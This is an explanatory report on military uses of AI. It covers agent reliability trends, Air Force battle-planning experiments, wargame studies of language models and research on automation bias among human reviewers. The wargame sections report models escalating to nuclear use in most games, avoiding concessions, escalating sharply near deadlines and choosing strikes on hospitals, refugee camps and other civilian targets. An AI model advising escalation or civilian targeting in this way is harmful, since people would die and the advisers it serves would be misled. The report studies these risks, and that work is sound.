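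Companies have begun to publish figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them for users.

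Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, which involved judgement, and Naam argues that popular forecasts overstate progress. The data also aren't a random sample of the companies' work, because people choose which tasks to give an agent. Even so, both figures are far below the three or four hours on METR's tests.

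*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check, but were weaker when success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

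Developers can train a model to write code over millions of attempts, checking each time whether the code runs. They have far fewer clear answers for training a model to judge whether a building is a lawful target, and some of those answers are wrong.

### Has reliability kept pace?

METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the wider findings.

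By one measure, reliability has improved about as fast as capability. METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which an agent is expected to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and the early Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of about 3.7 and the 50% horizon by a factor of at least 3.3. If an agent completed a task four times in five a year ago, its successors therefore complete it more often.

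The last few percentage points of reliability take longer to gain. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, as METR's earlier data suggested, and the curve through the two Mythos figures keeps its shape, a task with an 80% success rate today would reach about 93% in eight months, but 99% only after nearly two years.

Even the starting points are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling times changed by less than 10%. METR (2026) reported that its results had become more sensitive to analysts' choices, and correcting one mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Equal multiples also may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that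 moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours.

Rabanser and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion. Their overall reliability score improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The way they built the score may understate progress. Two-ninths of it measures how well agents cope with faults and format changes, where most models were already near the maximum. Another two-ninths measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing each time, which matters less if the answers are right. But the low consistency of the answers doesn't depend on how the researchers combined the scores.

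The two sets of results are compatible because METR measures how often agents succeed, while Rabanser and colleagues try to separate reliability from success. Newer agents fail less often on tasks of a given length, but there is much less evidence that anyone can predict which tasks they will fail. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent could be a useful assistant when a person approves its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable without that approval.

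## Language models as military planners and crisis advisers

An agent that is right nine times in ten could draft plans for a headquarters or advise it in a crisis. Experts can check a plan for an air strike against facts such as an aircraft's range. Crisis advice is much harder to test because questions such as whether to meet a nuclear threat with another threat have no established correct answer.

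### The Air Force's planning experiments

The best-documented public tests of AI planning are DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams, mostly from private companies, write tools for one part of battle management, and the Air Force compares the tools' output with the work of serving personnel. At least some of the tools seem to have used language models, since the organisers watched for hallucinations.

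*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the Air Force's account of an April 2025 exercise. Crews had to decide which actions were possible and permitted in response to something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it. They worked through one combat scenario unaided, then a similar one with new tools that generated possible solutions. According to the account, decisions with the tools took about a seventh of the time, the tools generated three times as many valid solutions, and the machines made errors at about the same rate as people. The crews always used the tools second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

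In the July experiment, the task was to find the best available weapon against a given target. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. That is 400 times as fast per option, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But the general added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Henley's official article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive and rates the software as about as accurate as people.

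In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports on the September experiment, in which teams wrote whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. Software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

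The 97% is the best score among several tools, while the 48% seems to cover all the human teams. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the crews under time pressure, with about 20 pages of new documents to remember. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could use, which staff at a wartime headquarters might not have time to do. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

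The Air Force graded the plans itself, and in its public accounts it doesn't describe the graders or their criteria, or say whether the graders knew which plans came from software. The much smaller CADET trial hid the source of each plan from its judges. Still, the gap between 97% and 48% is too large to dismiss. It suggests that software can help people plan outside their specialism if someone has prepared the data.

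### Plans that fail on one constraint

A plan works only if it meets every constraint. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon that the software chose for a target in cloudy weather. Such a plan could have the right aircraft, enough fuel and a safe route, and still fail because the weapon's sensor can't detect the target through the clouds.

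If a plan has to meet 30 constraints and the software gets each one right 99% of the time, only 74% of its plans will meet all 30, assuming the errors are independent. A faulty plan will probably still meet 29 of them, which makes the one error easy for a reviewing officer to miss.

In practice the errors probably aren't independent. Henley reports that one change to an algorithm in the July experiment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so a single flaw must have spoiled at least 20 of every 100 recommendations. Programmers can fix a flaw like that quickly once somebody finds it. Until then, extra options give little protection, because ten plans from software that ignores cloud cover may all depend on the same infrared weapon.

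The September experiment doesn't show that developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually. A tool could therefore have scored 97% without having to match a sensor to the weather.

Finding the bad plans also takes time. In July, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30% were invalid, each tool would have produced 1,800 bad solutions, and an officer would need 100 hours to check all 6,000 at one minute each. In practice, the officer would read only the few solutions that the software ranked highest for each problem, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of options.

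The officer also needs to know enough to recognise a mistake. The airman with no experience of electronic warfare could have used a tool to write a jamming plan in seconds, but might not have noticed its mistakes. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in September, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point, which is sensible if the person using them can tell which parts need fixing.

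### Joining the tools together

In the Air Force's model of battle management, writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps needed to produce an executable plan. If software did all 13, an error in one step could spoil the later ones, as can happen when an AI agent does a longer task.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, in which software from different companies passed data along a chain to identify possible actions, match weapons to them and build courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could finish five or six in the same time with the tool, according to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. His team had also had a week to practise. Ohlund said early trends showed much faster decisions, though the data was still being analysed, according to DefenseScoop's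 *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Neither account gives the share of plans that would have worked, so readers can't tell whether errors built up along the chain.

*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, September 2026) gives no figures for speed or viability either. In the article, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but graders will find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

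### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers who study crisis advice usually have language models play the leaders of countries in a wargame. Two studies from 2024 established this approach. Rivera and colleagues had models run several nations in simplified conflicts, and several of the models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

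Payne, of King's College London, then ran longer games with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. One state had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-taking leader.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the model whose action had changed was told it was accidental.

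At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and models made strategic nuclear threats in 76% of games. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme nuclear action. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but in roughly 650 choices, none picked any of the eight concessions among the 30 options.

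Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### The effect of deadlines

Payne ran nine games without a stated deadline and 12 with one. On his escalation scale, nuclear signalling starts at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450, strategic threats at 850, and all-out war is 1,000. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it won six of eight games. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before time ran out. It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

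This result is worrying because a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 too cautious. But the evidence that the deadline caused the change is weaker than it looks. Each deadline was part of a scenario's story, so GPT-5.2 faced different crises as well as different time limits, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects. The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins were spread at random across its 12 games, all four open-ended games would be losses about 3% of the time, and this was one of many comparisons in the study.

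The rules may also have encouraged a player about to lose on the final turn to escalate, because the game had no further penalty for doing so. A real government in the same position would still have a country to protect afterward.

Not all the other models reacted as GPT-5.2 did. Claude escalated to a median peak of about 850 with or without a deadline. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a pronounced bias toward escalation under time pressure. In Payne's games, that description fits GPT-5.2 much better than Claude.

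Deadlines also exposed a weakness in the models' forecasting, which matters because a crisis adviser has to predict what the other side will do. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were wrong by an average of only 85 points on the scale. But in one deadline game, when it was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in another game. It noted that its opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but it predicted another threat and lost to a strategic nuclear attack.

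### Which targets models choose

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (October 2025) adapts Rivera and colleagues' design to test whether models attack civilian sites. A single model plays all six nations in a 14-turn air crisis, and each nation takes up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list includes strikes on five military targets and on five "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, that serve both civilians and armed forces. It also includes strikes on five civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

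GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations. Ten were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with everything else the same.

Two of the four measures assess legal risk by counting the strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets in each simulation. An attack on a purely civilian site appears to break the legal rule that forces must distinguish civilian from military objects, while an attack on a dual-use site may be lawful but needs careful weighing. The other two measure harm, using a fixed death toll for each civilian or dual-use target, averaged from three real attacks: 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp, 210 for a hospital. One is the average toll per strike, and the other is the toll of the worst strike in each simulation. Both are useful because an average can hide a severe strike. For example, nine strikes on bridges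 and one on a hospital average only 25.5 deaths.

All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average toll was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. The average toll rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Since each target's toll is fixed, the models must have chosen more harmful targets as the crises went on.

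Six nations, each taking up to three actions a turn for 14 turns, can take at most 252 actions, so even Llama's strikes on civilians made up at most about 1.4% of that number. That is rare, but hardly acceptable in a planner that might propose bombing a refugee camp.

The evidence for differences between models is stronger than the evidence for differences between regions. A model could have the same 50% chance of attacking civilian sites in every simulation, regardless of region. With ten simulations per region, the number that included such attacks would still differ by four or more between two given regions about 12% of the time.

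The benchmark also misses some of the most likely causes of civilian deaths. It assigns no death toll to strikes on military targets, so bombing a command bunker under a block of flats counts as harmless. It also labels every target on its menu correctly, whereas planners at Minab appear to have had a school listed as a naval facility. A model that never chose "hospital" from the menu could still recommend bombing one that was listed as a barracks.

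### From games to war

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. The practical question is whether a model that escalates in a game would also advise a real commander to escalate.

One reason for doubt is that the models may have been playing the parts their prompts gave them. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini, playing that leader, said its erratic moves were meant to exploit that reputation. Some scenarios included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. The results are still relevant, because a nervous staff officer could write an equally leading prompt. But 95% is the rate of nuclear use under these instructions, and it can't be read as a general tendency of the models.

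In the games, each model also acted alone as a national leader, with no staff to object. By contrast, President Kennedy's advisers met for 43 hours during the Cuban missile crisis. In a headquarters, a model's recommendation to use nuclear weapons would alarm almost everyone who read it, so staff could probably keep its most extreme advice from being followed.

Officials who asked a model for options would find it hard to notice what it left out. If the models in Payne's games also avoided concessions when giving advice, a model that drafted three options for a president might never include a compromise, and each of the three could look reasonable. The games don't test this, because the models chose actions themselves rather than drafting options for someone else.

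It is also unclear how much less people would escalate than models. The most direct evidence available is that Lamparth and colleagues' experts were less aggressive than the models of the time, but Payne's tournament had no human players. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* cites Emery's hypothesis that highly abstract computer wargames encourage escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide its human cost. If that is right, people might also use nuclear weapons often under Payne's rules, and the game's design would account for part of the 95%.

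Payne contrasts his results with the record since 1945, in which no great-power crisis has ended in nuclear use. He notes that this record may be too short to show how strong the nuclear taboo is. The comparison is also between a game and reality, where leaders can die in the war they start. A better comparison would give experienced officials the same scenarios and rules, give half of them a model's advice, and test whether the advice changed what they did.

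### Differences between models

The studies give better evidence of how much models differ than of what any of them would do in a war. In one of Payne's scenarios, a test of an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game, while GPT-5.2, playing against itself, went no further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Llama made nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini from the same starting position. Payne ran only six games per pair of rivals, spread over different scenarios, so his games can't show how much a model's choices would vary if it replayed the same crisis. Other work has found this kind of inconsistency in language models.

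A headquarters that switches models, as the Pentagon did with Maven in 2026, may therefore get noticeably different advice from the same files. Neither Payne nor *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested Grok, one of the models Maven's users turned to, and the models they did test now have successors.

Before connecting a new model, a military could run it many times on the same crisis file, changing only the sentence about the deadline. This would show whether that one sentence can shift the model's advice from cautious to aggressive, though it wouldn't predict the model's advice in a real war.

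## What happens when a person checks the machine

Armed forces answer most worries about bad recommendations by pointing to the person who approves the recommendations. That person makes the system safer only by rejecting bad recommendations at a higher rate than good ones. An officer who approves everything stops no bad ones, and an officer who rejects at random stops the same share of good and bad ones.

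### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software has labelled a mobile crane as a rocket launcher, and an officer must approve the strike. To catch the mistake, the officer needs information that didn't come from the software, such as the original photograph or a phone call to someone who knows the site. The officer may still miss the mistake if they share the assumptions built into the software. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a system that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian, and a reviewer with the same idea of what a threat looks like probably won't notice the error.

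The officer also needs time to examine the photograph and enough knowledge to tell a crane from a launcher, since a trained analyst who has only ten seconds may do no better than a novice who has an hour.

Even an officer who spots the crane can't help without the authority to stop the strike, and may not use that authority if refusing carries a penalty. If a commander asks officers to explain their rejections but not their approvals, they will learn to approve. The penalty can be as small as extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took more effort. A form that takes one click to approve but requires a written explanation to reject would therefore favour approval, although the explanations would help developers fix the software.

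### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads officers to make errors of commission, such as approving the strike on the crane because the software labeled it a launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a real launcher because the software didn't mark it. Omissions are harder to study in a headquarters, because there is no record of a launcher that both the software and the officer missed. The Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may have made an error of omission.

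Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is right. An officer who has seen the software mistake a crane for a launcher might later dismiss its report of a real one.

Software that is rarely wrong is harder to supervise. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day sees about five errors a day if the software is wrong once in ten, and learns what they look like. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the officer sees an error about every 20 days, after approving some 999 good recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

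More accurate software can be much safer even if a reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that over 10,000 recommendations, one program makes 1,000 errors and a second makes 10. If the reviewer catches 80% of the first program's errors but only 10% of the second's, 200 errors get through from the first and nine from the second. It would be a mistake, though, to use the second program for riskier work on the assumption that the reviewer still catches 80% of the errors.

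Frequent, meaningless warnings can also make a reviewer less attentive. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that kept halting treatment with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

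Reviewers may also lose the skill that review depends on. An analyst who confirms the software's labels gets less practice at identifying vehicles than one who identifies them all day. Some evidence from medicine suggests that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. The experiments described below were too short to measure such a loss.

### The West Point experiment

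Kahn and colleagues' study is the most direct evidence on how future officers respond to an algorithm's mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in a survey experiment. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

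Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures and were told after each whether they were right. In the ten harder rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. Both limits are shorter than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer said he spent on each Lavender target, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

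After giving a first answer, a participant usually received advice from a supposed team member and could then keep or change the answer. The instructions described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They limited their main analysis to algorithmic advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

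| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The last row is a better guide to what happens when software is wrong, because it covers only trials with wrong advice. It also adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and accuracy in practice. The 95% intervals run from 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. If half the advice was wrong, the raw counts give similar rates, with cadets following 20 of 258 wrong recommendations (7.8%) and the public following 143 of 796 (18.0%).

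The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it, and report looking at advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But the 516 trials are close to the number expected if the analysis had included every easier round with algorithmic advice (236 cadets times five rounds times 44% is 519). In that case, cadets "rejected" 229 of about 258 correct recommendations, or 89%, but most of these cadets had probably already given the right answer and kept it. The study therefore gives little support for the claim that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

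The comparison of automation bias is sounder. There were only two possible answers, so a person could switch to the wrong one only after starting with the right one. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, so they probably started with more right answers that they could switch away from. This makes their lower rate of automation bias more impressive.

Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested source as for one still in testing, while the public group made almost no distinction. A commander would want a reviewer to make that distinction. Cadets were also more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people.

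It is unclear how much of this comes from West Point's training. The academy selects its students, and people who choose a military career may already differ from others before they arrive. The three years between the surveys also matter because ChatGPT and similar tools became widely available in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that this made little difference to an aircraft identification task, which is plausible but untested.

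The participants were students rather than serving analysts, and the cadets among them were the 45% of those invited who volunteered. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants couldn't correct an answer unless they had received advice. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the results are weak evidence of how cadets would supervise software that is nearly always right. In the rounds analysed, participants could see the evidence and check it in seconds, which would have been harder for an officer reading a file like the one on the Minab school.

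### Experience with AI in nine countries

The public group came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They gave the aircraft exercise to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including Russia and China. They expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it more than either novices or experts would.

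The results fit that prediction. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after getting advice from an algorithm. This rose to 25% for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had done well when practicing also switched less often, which suggests that confidence in their own ability made them rely less on advice.

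Half of the advice was meant to help, so switching isn't necessarily an error. A person who switches 16% of the time could be judging the advice carefully or ignoring good advice. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

In the West Point study, cadets knew more about AI and made fewer errors, but this doesn't confirm that knowledge of AI protects people. Within the combined sample, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. That analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curved relationship. A short course that takes staff from no knowledge of AI to a little might increase their reliance on it, so a military should test graduates of the course on how they handle wrong recommendations as well as on how AI works.

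### The Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes

Both kinds of error have occurred in war, where the stakes are much higher. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed its two crew. Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 but didn't fire. A week after that, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. Friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot engagements in the campaign, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports.

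The Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, investigated and found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the system, according to MIT Technology Review. The Board thought that the troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reports. Even a crew that doubted the computer would therefore have lacked good information to correct it.

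Automation bias alone does not explain the crews' mistakes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's loss on a faulty transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures, according to Aviation Week. If the procedures required crews to rely on the system more than its accuracy justified, more attentive operators would have been only part of the solution. The identification problem was also "not exactly a surprise" to the Board, which was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

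In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and substituted their own wrong judgement. The crew may not have distrusted the computer in particular, since people who believe they are under attack can also dismiss contrary evidence from a colleague.

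Training crews to doubt the machine might have saved the Tornado, but could have made the Vincennes error more likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. CSET, which published the paper, concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias or reduce it. It adds that accidents can happen even when efforts to reduce the bias succeed.

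### When people and AI do better together

It seems natural that a person and a machine together should beat either alone, since each can catch the other's mistakes. On average, experiments don't support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result as a standardised difference, roughly

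$$g=\frac{\text{average with AI and person together}-\text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A positive $g$ means that the combination of person and AI did better. On average, the combination did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64, a fairly large improvement) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g$ = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54).

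In one experiment, people advised by an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI's advice reached only 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it. If so, human review will add less as software becomes more accurate than the reviewers.

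Later work found much the same for generative AI, which includes language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis showed no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

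*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer, though they would also have accepted all of its errors.

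These averages don't show whether a headquarters should keep its reviewers. Most of the experiments counted every error equally, but bombing a school is far worse than missing a truck. A reviewer could lower the average score and still be worth having if the few errors they caught were the worst ones. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI also both did the whole job, whereas an officer may know something the software doesn't. In a new war, people may not know in advance whether the officer or the software is better.

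### How often experts follow wrong advice

Medical studies differ widely on what happens when a person checks the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The error rate of 12 in 40 is artificial, but the experiment shows that years of practice don't reliably protect an expert from being misled by a wrong suggestion.

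In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all readings and 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% figure is close to the cadets' rate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, reported automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not measurably increase that rate, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect a change, but it seemed to make the bias more severe.

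The spread is likely due partly to differences in how easily people could check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. A cadet could compare an aircraft's tail with a diagram, while a radiologist has to interpret faint shadows on a mammogram. A blurred satellite image of a warehouse is probably closer to the mammogram, so the cadets' 8.3% may be too optimistic for much targeting work.

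### Training and feedback

The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training but can't prove one, and the mammogram results show that experience helps only partly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated study of breast imaging, found that a higher level of training strongly protected against automation bias. But the study included only 20 residents, and the paper recommends a larger test.

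Learning from results may matter as much as general expertise. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis. It found tentative evidence that people and AI worked together better in studies where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't.

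Targeting staff rarely get such feedback. After a strike they may never learn what a building was used for, and a target they reject produces no result. A headquarters could add archived cases with known answers to the normal workload, including some with deliberate errors. Reviewers would then see mistakes often enough to stay alert, and their commander would learn how many they catch. The headquarters would have to keep these cases well away from any real fire order.

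### Showing uncertainty and sources

Many designers would show the reviewer a confidence score or an explanation. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, neither significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 analysis found that explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone, but this result was exploratory and the studies differed in many other ways. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

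Citing sources can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. When they had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if a citation seemed to support it. Citations also helped physicians accept good advice, which they did in 77% of cases when a source seemed to support it and 34% when none did.

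A military should still show officers the evidence. The physicians used the citations sensibly, since the AI was right more often when its sources supported its answer. But an explanation that the software selects or writes is not independent information, so an officer who sees a label, a confidence score and a written justification still needs to see the photograph.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

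Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first should reduce the influence of the software's answer on how they see the evidence. The West Point participants and Chanda and colleagues' physicians both answered first, but some still gave up right answers. The physicians switched to the AI's answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so neither measured how much the order helped.

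*AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both uses improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. So the evidence for having a person check the AI is weaker than the popularity of this remedy might suggest.

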